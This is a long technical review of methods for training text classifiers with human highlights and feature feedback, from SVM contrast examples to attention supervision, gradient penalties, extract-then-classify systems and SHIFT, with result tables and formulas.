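| Training reviews | None highlighted | Half highlighted | All highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
| 1,600 | 88.5 | 91.7 | 92.2 |

With 1,600 reviews, highlights removed about a third of the errors. Most of the benefit came from the first half of the highlights, and with 800 reviews, nearly all of it did. Zaidan and colleagues also simulated a lazy annotator by keeping a random fraction of the highlights in every review, and this worked about as well as fully highlighting a fraction of the reviews.

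Highlighting 800 reviews gave slightly higher accuracy than labelling another 800 (89.3 against 88.5 percent). The two options take about the same time, since highlighting roughly doubled the time that most annotators spent on a review. However, the difference in accuracy amounts to fewer than two test reviews. The gain from 88.5 to 92.2 percent amounts to about seven reviews and was statistically significant.

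All of these scores are in-domain, so they can't show whether the SVM stopped relying on words like "horror". A method could reach 92.2 percent by learning the opinion words faster while still using every spurious feature.

### What the unhighlighted text adds

Zaidan and colleagues also trained ordinary SVMs on parts of the reviews. Deleting all the highlighted phrases from the training reviews made the classifier significantly worse, so the highlights contained much of the evidence. But training on the highlighted phrases alone made it even worse. Treating each phrase as a separate training example helped somewhat, but the classifier was still less accurate than one trained on whole reviews.

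This result seems strange because the highlights are supposed to be the reasons for the label. Part of the explanation is that the annotator left some opinion words unmarked, and an SVM trained only on the highlights cannot learn them. The unmarked text also contains spurious features, which help on more reviews from the same site. An in-domain test cannot separate these two explanations. In Kaushik and colleagues' noise test on the same reviews, the SVM also lost more in-domain accuracy without the unmarked words than without the marked ones.

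So highlights work better as an addition to the full text than as a filter on it. Contrast examples use them this way, since the SVM still trains on every complete review.

### Modelling the annotator

The contrast method makes no use of the fact that an annotator read past "horror" without marking it. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, developed a method that does. They trained two models together. One is a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, with weights *θ*. The other predicts which words the annotator will highlight, given the review, its label and *θ*. Training maximises

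Σ log *p*(label | review, *θ*) + *C* Σ log *p*(highlights | review, label, *θ*, *φ*)

where *φ* describes the annotator's habits. The second model assumes that people tend to highlight words whose weights support the label and to avoid words whose weights oppose it. In one fitted model, "succeeds" had a weight of 0.13, and this made it seven times as likely, in terms of odds, to be highlighted in a positive review as a word with no weight.

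Zaidan and Eisner deliberately kept the second model, which predicts the highlights, from learning directly that annotators often mark "great". If it could learn this, it would predict those highlights well without improving the classifier. Instead, training can only account for them by raising the word's weight in the classifier. The reverse should happen with "horror". A large negative weight would predict that annotators highlight the word in negative reviews, so if they don't, training should shrink the weight.

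The model also allows for sloppy highlighting. *φ* includes how long an annotator's highlights tend to be and whether they end at punctuation, so the model can attribute the highlighting of "romance" in "the romance was enchanting" to a habit of marking whole phrases. The constant *C* has to be small, between 1/300 and 1/50, because 100 reviews contain only 100 labels but about 74,000 words, each highlighted or not. Without *C*, training concentrated on predicting highlights, and the classifier became noticeably less accurate.

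With 100 training reviews, this method added between three and six points for each of four annotators, while contrast examples added between one and three. It also beat the contrast method at every larger training size, but the lead was not significant at 200, 1,000 or 1,600 reviews. Its clearer advantage is that it needs no deletions, which are easy to make in a review but harder in a photograph, where it is unclear what should replace a highlighted region.

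### Training on what remains

Abedin, Ng and Khan (2011), in *Learning Cause Identifiers from Annotator Rationales*, tried the contrast method on a harder task. Their classifiers used aviation incident reports to predict which of 14 causes, such as fatigue or weather, contributed to each incident. They had 1,233 highlighted reports for training and 1,000 for testing.

They added "residue examples", which keep one highlight and delete everything else. The classifier must again score the original report higher than these by a margin. The table shows precision (the share of assigned causes that were correct), recall (the share of true causes that the classifiers found) and the F-score, which combines the two.

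| Training | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 50.8 | 36.2 | 42.2 |
| With contrast examples | 49.9 | 38.1 | 43.2 |
| With residue examples | 36.9 | 72.8 | 49.0 |
| With both | 36.4 | 68.5 | 47.5 |
| With highlighted phrases as extra features | 56.0 | 38.8 | 45.8 |

Contrast examples barely helped here. Residue examples raised the F-score by almost seven points by doubling recall, but precision fell. Reports rarely explain why a factor such as fatigue was not a cause, so all the pseudoexamples in these runs were positive, which probably made the classifiers more likely to label a report positive. Abedin and colleagues did not compare them with an ordinary SVM with a lowered threshold, which might have had a similar effect. Using the highlighted phrases as extra features is the more convincing improvement because it raised both precision and recall.

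Residue examples are also a poor choice for removing spurious features. In the two-word review, the residue is "boring", and subtracting it from the original leaves the pseudoexample "horror" with a negative label. Abedin and colleagues wanted this effect because they expected annotators to miss some of the evidence, but it applies to everything in the unmarked text.

### Labelling words instead of documents

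A person can also judge words without reading any document. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, combined questions about words with questions about documents. In their experiments, people identified over half of the most relevant features, and labelling a word took much less time than labelling a document.

Zaidan and Eisner's method multiplies a relevant word's value by ten in every document. The word then needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect, so the SVM relies on it more. In "boring horror", after the value of "boring" is multiplied by ten, "boring" supplies 99 percent of the score and "horror" supplies the other 1 percent.

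Druck, Mann and McCallum (2008), in *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, trained a classifier without labelled documents. An annotator assigns a word such as "puck" to hockey rather than baseball, and discards words such as "the". Training then adjusts the classifier until its average prediction on unlabelled documents containing "puck" is close to 90 percent hockey. On one task, separating posts about IBM computers from posts about Macs, one minute of labelling words gave 80 percent accuracy, compared with 77 percent for ten minutes of labelling documents.

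Many different weights would satisfy these requirements, so Druck and colleagues added a preference for many small weights over a few large ones. As a result, "goal" gets some of the weight too if it often appears with "puck". This is how a few labelled words can produce a usable classifier, but it is the wrong behaviour for "horror", which will pick up a negative weight if it often appears with "boring", even though nobody labelled it negative.

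Labels on isolated words also lose the context. Abedin and colleagues' annotators often marked "attitude" as evidence that a pilot's attitude had contributed to an incident. This led to errors, including one on a report in which the pilot "got into a dangerous attitude", meaning the angle of the aircraft. Zaidan and Eisner also object that a word's usefulness depends on which other words the classifier has. With highlights, the training procedure determines how useful each word is, and researchers can reuse the highlights with a different set of features.

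### How much data feedback can save

Poulis and Dasgupta (2017), in *Learning with feature feedback*, proved that identifying the relevant words can reduce the number of texts a linear classifier needs. Their method weakens the penalty on the weights of relevant words by a factor *c*. This is equivalent to multiplying those words' values by √*c*, so the method closely resembles Raghavan and colleagues' scaling.

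Their theorem limits the gap between a classifier's average loss on *n* training texts and on new texts from the same source. The main term in the limit is proportional to

√((*U*/*c* + *R*)/*n*)

where *R* is the sum of the squared values of a text's relevant words and *U* is the same sum for all its other words. Suppose that every text has *R* = 0.05 and *U* = 0.95. With *c* = 20, *U*/*c* + *R* falls from 1 to just under 0.1, so a tenth as many texts give the same guarantee.

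The proof assumes that annotators have found every word the ideal classifier would use. If they miss words that hold a tenth of its squared weight, the same calculation gives a saving of about 3.5 times instead of ten. The guarantee also applies only to texts from the training source, so it would still hold if the ideal in-domain classifier used "horror" and annotators marked it as relevant.

Poulis and Dasgupta simulated the annotator by choosing words that predicted the label well in the data, a method that could also select "horror". Feedback on a few words helped considerably with up to 500 documents, but they report that the benefit fades as labelled data become plentiful.

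### When a word stands for a topic

Poulis and Dasgupta's other model deals with vague feedback. An annotator who marks "filibuster" in an article about politics probably has the whole topic of legislation in mind, so the model treats each document as a mixture of *T* topics. Some topics each predict one of *k* labels, and the rest are ambiguous. A document gets the label of one of its predictive topics, drawn at random in proportion to their shares of the document.

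From labelled documents alone, even finding topic labels that could have produced the data is NP-complete, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. With feedback it becomes a matter of counting. Each marked word selects one or more topics, and the algorithm records the document's label for each. Once a topic has at least *n*₀ selections, it receives a label if that label accounts for at least a share *λ* of them. All these decisions are correct with probability 1 − *δ* if

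*n*₀ ≥ (6/*λ*) ln(*Tk*/*δ*)

The theorem as printed has *δ* outside the logarithm, but the proof needs it inside.

This guarantee requires that the annotator not be systematically misleading. When the annotator's words select a topic, the right label must come up at least 2*λ* of the time and any wrong label at most *λ*/2 of the time. The annotator must also not keep avoiding some of the predictive topics, or the number of documents needed may be large. If *P* topics are predictive and all are equally common, this number grows in proportion to *P* ln(*Tk*), so feedback reduces it most when few topics are predictive.

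For one experiment with 200 topics, 20 labels and *λ* = 0.1, the theorem requires 678 selections per topic for 95 percent confidence, but Poulis and Dasgupta used two. Its assumptions also fit film reviews badly. An ambiguous topic has no right label, so the theorem assumes that each label comes up at most *λ*/2 of the time, where *λ* is at most one half. With only two labels, those shares can't add up to one. The theorem therefore covers sentiment analysis only if annotators never select an ambiguous topic. An annotator who highlights "the romance was enchanting" might be selecting one.

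### Explaining the difference between two examples

*Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) studies a kind of feedback that lies between a highlight and an edit. The learner makes a prediction and justifies it with an earlier example, such as "a seahorse is a mammal, like a horse". If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label, fish, and names a feature that separates the two animals, in this case that the seahorse lives in water. Like a counterfactual edit, this feedback identifies a difference between two examples with different labels, but nobody has to write a new example.

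The theory assumes that the examples fall into *m* groups, each with a single label, and that a single feature is enough to separate any two groups with different labels. For example, "lives in water" separates a group containing seahorses from a group containing horses, even though it doesn't separate all fish from all mammals. The learner keeps a list of rules, each built around one earlier example, and a default answer for anything that matches no rule. When a rule makes a mistake, the learner adds a condition to it, such as that the animal must not live in water. When the default answer is wrong, the learner starts a new rule.

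No two rules represent the same group, so there are at most *m* rules. Each new condition permanently excludes another group from the rule, so no rule has more than *m* conditions. Since every mistake adds one condition, the learner makes at most *m*² mistakes, however many features there are. Dasgupta and colleagues ran the algorithm with a simulated teacher on 101 animals with 21 features, and the algorithm made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly.

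The limit holds for examples in any order, so it would still hold if the reviews switched from films to appliances, as long as the same *m* groups covered both and the teacher kept correcting mistakes. The difficulty with real text is keeping *m* small. Giving every review its own group always satisfies the assumptions, but the limit is then useless because *m* equals the number of reviews.

### Teachers who make mistakes

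Human teachers sometimes give a wrong label or a misleading feature. In *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) showed that treating such exceptions as extra groups can fail badly, because a single exception may require more groups than there are features. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than on the order of *m*² mistakes, even with a perfect teacher. Their algorithm tolerates *k* exceptions, but the limit on its mistakes grows with the square of *k*.

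Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, reduced the limit to *m*(*m* − 1) + *mk* by making the 2018 algorithm delete any rule that reaches *m* conditions. A rule that long must have come from an exception or have a condition based on one. With ten groups and five exceptions, the limit is 140 mistakes, compared with 915 for the 2020 algorithm if all the exceptions may involve the same feature.

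*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) drops the assumption about groups and examines how much such explanations can help in general. In its most extreme example, each item is an infinite list of zeros and ones, and a single unknown position determines the label. A learner that receives only labels can keep making mistakes forever, while one that receives explanations makes one mistake, because the first correction reveals the position.

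Explanations can also make a teacher's errors more harmful. If the best algorithm makes at most *d* mistakes with a perfect teacher, Bar Oz and colleagues prove that *k* exceptions can raise the number to about (*k* + 1)*d*, and for some problems no algorithm does substantially better. With labels alone, the corresponding limit is *k* plus terms of the order of √(*kd*) and *d*. So in the worst case, each faulty explanation adds about as many mistakes as learning the whole task again, whereas each wrong label adds little more than one when there are many of them.

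## Ways to train a neural network on highlights

A developer can add counterfactual edits to the training set and train as before, because each edit is a text with a label. In a footnote to their 2020 follow-up, Kaushik and colleagues call this straightforward, but say it is less clear how to train deep networks effectively on highlights. Zaidan and colleagues' method for SVMs subtracts a shortened review from the full one and trains on the difference. This works because a linear classifier's score for the difference equals the difference between its scores for the two reviews. That equality doesn't hold for a neural network, so the method can't be applied directly.

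Most of the alternatives change the training loss, the number that training minimizes. For a classifier, this is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. These methods add a second term that measures how far the network departs from the annotator's highlights. They differ mainly in which part of the network they compare with the highlights.

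### Attention supervision

The most direct comparison is between the highlights and the network's attention weights. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, used this comparison to train BERT on about 550,000 SNLI pairs. Annotators had explained each pair's label by highlighting words and writing a sentence. For the premise "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed", the written explanation was "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims". The researchers took "dog", "sleeping" and "swims" from this explanation as the important words.

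BERT puts a special marker at the start of every text, and the classifier bases its answer on the marker's final representation. Stacey and colleagues supervised the attention that this marker pays to each word in the last layer, which worked better than supervising earlier layers. With *e*ᵢ = 1 for a marked word and 0 for any other, the target and the loss are:

- Target: *d*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ / Σⱼ *e*ⱼ
- Loss: task loss + (*λ*/*H*) Σₕ Σᵢ (*a*ₕᵢ − *d*ᵢ)²

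Here *a*ₕᵢ is the attention that head *h* gives to word *i*, *H* is the number of supervised heads, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The target divides the attention equally among the marked words.

The table shows the penalty calculation for one head on the review "boring horror film, terrible acting", in which an annotator has highlighted "boring" and "terrible". The attention weights are invented.

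| | boring | horror | film | terrible | acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark *e* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Target *d* | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Attention *a* | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Squared difference | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Push on the word's score | +0.17 | −0.26 | 0.00 | +0.10 | 0.00 |

The squared differences add up to 0.38. If the network gives the label "negative" a probability of 0.8, the task loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22, and with *λ* = 1 the total is 0.60. The last row shows how the penalty would change the scores from which the network computes its attention, before scaling by the size of the training step. The penalty lowers the score of "horror" and raises the scores of both highlighted words. The attention on "terrible" is further from its target than the attention on "boring", but its score rises less, because changing a word's score has little effect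 on its attention when that attention is small.

Attention heads can serve different functions, so training all of them to match an annotator's highlights may be unwise. Stacey and colleagues supervised the 12 heads in the last layer one at a time, ranked them by how much the supervision helped, and then tried supervising the top one, three, six, nine or all 12 together. They chose three heads for BERT, with *λ* = 1.

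They also tested whether it mattered which words were highlighted, since any penalty on attention might help by discouraging extreme weights. Accuracy on SNLI was 89.8 percent without supervision, 90.2 percent with it, and 89.5 percent when they shuffled the targets among the words. The choice of words mattered, although the gain was small.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested attention supervision more widely in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, with four models and 14 versions of six datasets. Instead of squared differences, they used binary cross-entropy, which compares each weight with the 1 or 0 in the mask. Because attention weights add up to one, they can't match a mask that highlights more than one word. In the five-word example, the best possible weights are 0.5 on each highlighted word, which still leaves an average penalty of 0.28 per word.

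Supervision raised the average score in six to eight of the 14 cases, depending on the model. Kamp and colleagues trained each model only three times per case and used resampling to check which improvements were consistent. The improvement was consistent in five of six cases for BERT, three of seven for Pythia, two of eight for ModernBERT and none of six for GPT-Neo. Pythia and GPT-Neo are small language models that process text from left to right, as today's large ones do, so their results suggest the method may not work well on current systems.

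### Satisfying the penalty without using the words

Even if training moves all the attention in the five-word review onto "boring" and "terrible", which brings the penalty to zero, the network may still base its answer on "horror". An earlier layer can copy the information from "horror" to the position of "boring", where the last layer reads it. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* showed that networks do this when researchers penalise attention to gender words. Because training supervises only three heads, the network could also get the information from "horror" through the other nine.

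In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) checked whether something similar happens when the penalty comes from human rationales. They fine-tuned a variant of RoBERTa on SST, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, and compared the rationales with several attributions, including some not used in training. Two of these, ALTI and DecompX, trace each word's contribution through all the layers.

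The first four numeric columns show how well each attribution picked out the rationale words, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. The last two give F1 scores for classification, in percent. In the "forced" rows, Ferreira and colleagues required training to keep the penalty close to its minimum, rather than only adding it to the loss.

| Training | Last-layer attention | Attention rollout | ALTI | DecompX | F1 on SST | F1 on IMDb |
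|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 35.6 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 94.4 | 91.2 |
| Penalty on last-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 91.9 |
| Penalty on rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 94.1 | 91.9 |
| Forced, last-layer attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 |
| Forced, rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 89.2 |

The ordinary penalty on last-layer attention made that attention match human highlights much more closely, but ALTI's score rose by only 5.5 points and DecompX's did not rise. Ferreira and colleagues examined the attention layer by layer and found that only the top layer had changed. Even forcing the attention to match the highlights made little difference to the other measures.

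Rollout combines the attention of every layer, so a target set on it is harder to meet by moving information around. With an ordinary penalty, training mostly reduced the task loss and did little to meet the target. When the researchers forced the network to meet it, all the attributions showed more reliance on the rationale words, but accuracy fell on SST and on every outside dataset.

These results cast some doubt on the idea behind attention supervision. The ordinary penalty slightly improved average accuracy on other datasets, but apparently not by making the network use the highlighted words. Ferreira and colleagues trained each version 15 times and found that much of the improvement came from fewer runs doing badly on those datasets. The version that did rely on the highlighted words was worse than the one trained without a penalty.

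However, the SST rationales differ from ordinary highlights because researchers derived them by a rule from sentiment labels that people had given to individual phrases. Ordinary highlights might leave out different words. Kaushik and colleagues' noise test still supports the same conclusion, since BERT lost accuracy on Yelp when they replaced the words that editors had left unchanged.

### Penalising the gradient on irrelevant inputs

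A penalty on gradients comes closer to the network's actual behaviour, because the gradient measures how the output responds to each input, whatever route the information takes. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed this method two years before the debate about attention. A person marks the inputs that should not matter, and the loss for a set of examples becomes:

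Σₙ (task loss) + *λ*₁ Σₙ Σ_d (*A*ₙ_d · ∂/∂*x*ₙ_d Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ)² + *λ*₂ Σ *θ*²

*A*ₙ_d is 1 if input *d* is irrelevant in example *n* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to label *k*. The last term is the usual penalty on large weights. Ross and colleagues shrink the irrelevant gradients instead of enlarging the relevant ones because nobody knows how large a relevant gradient should be. If a network is already certain of its answer, a small change to an important input may rightly have no effect.

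The two-word review "boring horror" illustrates how the penalty affects a linear classifier. Each word's input is 1 when the word is present. Weights of −1 for both words give a total of −2, or a probability of 0.12 for "positive". The gradient inside the brackets is then each word's weight times 0.76, so marking "horror" as irrelevant adds a penalty of 0.76² = 0.58. Weights of −2 for "boring" and 0 for "horror" give the same prediction with no penalty, so training with the mark favors them, whereas training on the labels alone would not distinguish between the two solutions.

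In their main image experiment, Ross and colleagues added a misleading clue to a standard set of handwritten digits. Each training image had a small grey square in a random corner, and its shade revealed the digit. In the test images, the shade was random. A network trained without the penalty reached 99.6 percent accuracy on the training images and 55 percent on the test images. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy recovered to 96 percent, the level the same network reaches on ordinary digits. The method worked equally well when the researchers attached flower measurements to breast cancer records and marked the flower measurements as irrelevant.

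An even simpler experiment used 5-by-5 coloured images that a network could classify correctly by checking either whether the four corners had the same colour or whether three pixels in the top row all had different colours. Without any markings, the network always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, or 5 percent of the data, made it learn the top-row rule instead. Fifty marked images were enough if every training step included some of them.

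### From irrelevant squares to unmarked words

In these experiments, the researchers knew which inputs were misleading because they had planted them. A highlight instead shows which words are relevant, so the developer has to assume that all the others are irrelevant and penalise those.

Ross and colleagues also tried this on the coloured images, penalising the network for using any pixel except the corners. It reached 95 percent accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty. Those marks were perfect, but annotators of film reviews leave some of the evidence unmarked. The penalty would then discourage the network from using that evidence, much as incomplete editing does. Ross and colleagues expected human marks to be imprecise and gave this as a reason to penalise the unwanted inputs instead of deleting them.

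The strength of the penalty is hard to choose. Developers normally try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out data, but held-out reviews from the same site contain the same spurious features, so this method would favour a weak penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising *λ*₁ until the penalty and the task loss are about equal. In their test, being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much stronger penalty reduced the network to guessing.

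Gradients also describe only small changes, whereas editing a text replaces one whole word with another. A network's output could stay the same under tiny changes to the embedding of "horror" and still change when "comedy" replaces it. Ross and colleagues accept that gradients are only a first approximation. They used them partly for speed, since the penalty requires a new explanation of every example at every training step. A gradient for a newsgroup post took about half a millisecond, whereas LIME, a popular method that repeatedly alters the input, took 2.6 seconds.

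Ross and colleagues did not train on highlighted text, but Ferreira and colleagues did, using a related attribution, the gradient multiplied by the input. Adding it as an ordinary penalty changed little. When they forced the attributions to match the highlights, the average F1 score on a set of long film reviews fell from 91.0 to 75.8, and results varied widely between runs.

*Right for the Right Reasons* also describes a version that needs no marks. The researchers train a network, find the inputs with the largest gradients, penalise those gradients, and train again. Each round yields a classifier that relies on different inputs. An expert can then choose the one with the best reasons, which means judging a few trained classifiers instead of thousands of texts. On the digits, one round was enough to stop the network relying on the grey squares. On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity,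 the method produced a series of different word lists, but test accuracy was unstable.

### Predicting the highlights as a second task

Instead of constraining how a network reaches its answer, a developer can ask it for the highlights as well. Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction*, wanted a classifier that shows users the evidence for its label, so that they can check it quickly. They had 25,000 labelled film reviews for training but only 1,200 with highlights. Their loss was therefore, in effect:

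−Σ log *p*(label | text) − Σ log *p*(highlights | text, label)

where the first sum covers all the reviews and the second only the highlighted ones. One BERT network supplies the word representations for both parts. A small additional component then decides which words to mark. This component, a conditional random field, takes account of whether the previous word was marked, so it tends to select whole phrases.

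The network can also take account of the label. "Brilliant" becomes more likely to be marked if the review is positive and less likely if it is negative, so users can ask for evidence for either label. In one review that defends a film against its critics, the network picked "this movie is unfunny and dreadfully boring" as evidence for "negative" and "an enjoyable movie and a good time" as evidence for "positive".

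Pruthi and colleagues measured how well the words each method marked matched human highlights, again using an F1 score out of 100. Choosing the words with the highest attention weights, with no training on highlights, scored 27.7. Attention supervision scored 43.1, the conditional random field without the classification task 42.6, and the combined method 46.3 when it used the predicted label. With fewer than 100 highlighted reviews, attention supervision did best on this task because it has no new component to train. Label accuracy was nearly the same for BERT alone (93.1 percent) and the combined method (93.2 percent).

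Compared with training on each task alone, training on both made the network better at finding the evidence but not noticeably better at classifying new reviews from the same source. The design does little to make the network base its label on the words it marks. In the five-word review, it can mark "boring" and "terrible" but base the label on "horror", and both parts of the loss will still be small. The two tasks influence each other only through the shared representations, and a large network can hold both kinds of information.

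Pruthi and colleagues' conditional random field can learn directly which words annotators mark. Someone who sees the marked words might then believe that the classifier used them, so the marked words would be another plausible explanation that need not be faithful. Zaidan and Eisner's linear model of the annotator, which inspired the method, avoided this problem by not letting the part that predicts highlights learn directly which words annotators mark.

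### Classifying only the extracted words

The surest way to stop a classifier from using "horror" is to delete the word before the classifier sees it. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, built a system called FRESH on this principle. It uses three models in turn:

- The *support* model is an ordinary classifier that reads the full text. Its attention weights or gradients give every word a score.
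- The *extractor* keeps the words with the highest scores, or the continuous passage with the highest total, and discards the rest. It can be a simple rule or a separate network trained to predict which words to keep.
- The *predictor* learns to classify the texts from the extracted words alone, and sees only extracted words when it classifies new texts.

Human highlights can serve as training targets for the extractor. If the extractor keeps word *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, its loss is the binary cross-entropy −Σᵢ [*t*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *t*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)]. The target *t*ᵢ can come from the support model's scores, an annotator's marks, or a mixture of the two. The predictor has the usual task loss.

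Earlier systems trained the extractor and the classifier together, rewarding the extractor whenever the classifier was right. Pruthi and colleagues point out that in one such method, the extractor could read the whole review, work out the label, and keep a full stop if the review is positive and a comma if it is negative. The classifier would be right every time, but the extracted text would be worthless as evidence. FRESH does not reward the extractor for helping the predictor, so training does not encourage the extractor to encode the label this way.

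The predictor can only use the words it receives, so the extracted words are a faithful explanation of the predictor even if the attention weights that selected them did not reflect how the support model worked. But that does not explain why those words were chosen. Without human highlights, the support model may well have picked "horror", and the predictor would then learn from it. Training the extractor on highlights could keep such words out. In Jain and colleagues' tests, adding highlights improved accuracy slightly on one of two datasets and did not help on the other, but these tests did not include data from another source.

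### The cost of cutting the context

Deleting most of a text also deletes information that the label depends on. The table gives F1 scores for BERT-type models that read the full text and for the best of four versions of FRESH. The extractor was not trained on human highlights in any of these results.

| Task | Average length in words | Share kept | Full text | Extracted words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
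| Sentiment of single sentences (SST) | 17 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Topics of news articles | 30 | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Questions about a passage | 297 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Results of medical trials | 349 | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of long film reviews | 728 | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The long film reviews lost almost nothing, while the single sentences lost nine points. A long review repeats its verdict many times, whereas a fifth of a 17-word sentence is about three words, which may include "bad" but not the "not" in front of it. Jain and colleagues found that people shown a random continuous passage containing 30 percent of a film review still judged the sentiment correctly 84 percent of the time. That rose to 92 percent with FRESH's best continuous passages and 99 percent with human highlights.

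Natural language inference is harder because the label depends on how two sentences relate. Deleting "with only a camera" from the edited premise about the man on the river bank would remove the reason for the contradiction. When Katakkar and colleagues trained this kind of system on inference pairs with highlights, BERT's in-domain F1 score fell from 88.7 to 77.7.

The difficulty remains even when the highlights are extracted perfectly. An annotator who had read the whole text considered these words enough to justify the label, but the predictor has to interpret them without the rest of the text.

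### Removing features inside the network

All these methods require someone to mark individual texts. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) instead had a person judge the network's internal features. A feature is a recurring pattern in the network's representations, such as one that becomes active when a text refers to a woman. If a classifier uses an irrelevant feature, the developer can switch it off for every text at once.

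Finding the patterns takes some work, because a single number in a representation often takes part in several unrelated concepts. Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a representation **x** as a sum:

**x** = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ **v**ᵢ + **b** + error

Each **v**ᵢ is the direction of one internal feature, *f*ᵢ is how active that feature is, and **b** is a constant. Training penalises the error, and it also penalises the total activity so that only a few features are active at a time. The autoencoders had 64 times as many features as there were numbers in the representation, so each feature could have a narrow meaning.

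Their method for correcting a classifier is called SHIFT. It has four steps:

- Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each internal feature were set to zero, and keep the features with large effects.
- Have a person inspect each of these and decide whether it is relevant to the task. The person sees the texts that activate the feature most strongly and the words that it makes the language model more likely to produce.
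- Set the irrelevant features to zero.
- Optionally, train the corrected classifier a little more on the original data.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on the task of telling professors from nurses in short professional biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels fitted gender and profession equally well, and more such data could not have shown which was intended. The classifier used the representations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters.

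The first step found 67 influential features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including features that promote language associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A classifier that depended only on profession would match gender 50 percent of the time. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for the worst of the four groups |
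|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with the help of gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with the help of gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The original classifier had mostly learned gender. Removing the 55 features corrected most of this, and further training brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced data. The further training used the same one-sided biographies, so the classifier could have learned to use gender again in some other way, but it did not.

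Choosing features by human judgement worked as well as choosing them with gender labels from the balanced data, and better for the worst group. It also took little time, since the researchers made only 67 decisions, regardless of the number of biographies. The sparse autoencoders were essential. Marks and colleagues tried the same procedure with individual neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even choosing neurons with the help of gender labels worked much less well.

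This method also removes information, which attention supervision does not do. The researchers tested the corrected classifier on people whose gender was atypical for their profession, so any hidden use of gender would have shown up in the results.

SHIFT has different weaknesses. Someone must first train sparse autoencoders for the model, which takes a lot of computing but only has to be done once. The autoencoders also capture the model's representations incompletely. In Pythia-70M, the error term contained between 1 and 15 percent of the variation, and nobody can inspect a spurious feature hidden there. The method also works best when the unwanted information is a recognisable concept that is clearly separate from the task, as gender is from profession. A feature that represents cheaply made horror films might be partly about genre and partly about quality, and the person would have to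 keep or remove all of it.

The evidence from SHIFT comes from one small model and one pair of occupations. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) extends the idea to medical text with a method called CAST, which blocks unwanted concepts during fine-tuning instead of removing them afterwards. In a test on ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT for clinical notes, blocking concepts related to artifacts in the data improved the predictions, while blocking those related to mortality made them worse. The researchers blocked the same number of internal features in both cases, so the amount of information removed is less likely to explain the difference.

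## What highlighting gains in practice

Highlighting would match counterfactual editing if it added a few points of out-of-domain accuracy on sentiment and almost nothing on inference. Many researchers have trained neural networks on highlights, and their results vary with the task, the network and the source of the test texts.

### Film reviews

Highlights had raised in-domain accuracy very little since BERT appeared, so by 2021 they had a poor reputation for improving neural networks. Katakkar and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind counterfactual editing, suspected that highlights might instead help on texts from other sources. They trained BERT and ELECTRA, a similar pretrained network, on 1,200 of the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had highlighted.

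They compared ordinary training on labels with two methods that use highlights. In joint extraction, the network also learns to predict which words are highlighted. In extract-then-classify, a separate extractor trained on the highlights selects words, and the classifier sees only those words. The table shows average accuracy in percent over five training runs.

| Test texts | BERT, labels only | BERT, joint extraction | BERT, extract-then-classify | ELECTRA, labels only | ELECTRA, joint extraction | ELECTRA, extract-then-classify |
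|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 85.9 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Revised IMDb reviews | 89.3 | 91.6 | 87.5 | 91.6 | 93.7 | 91.5 |
| SST sentences | 77.6 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 74.0 | 77.2 |
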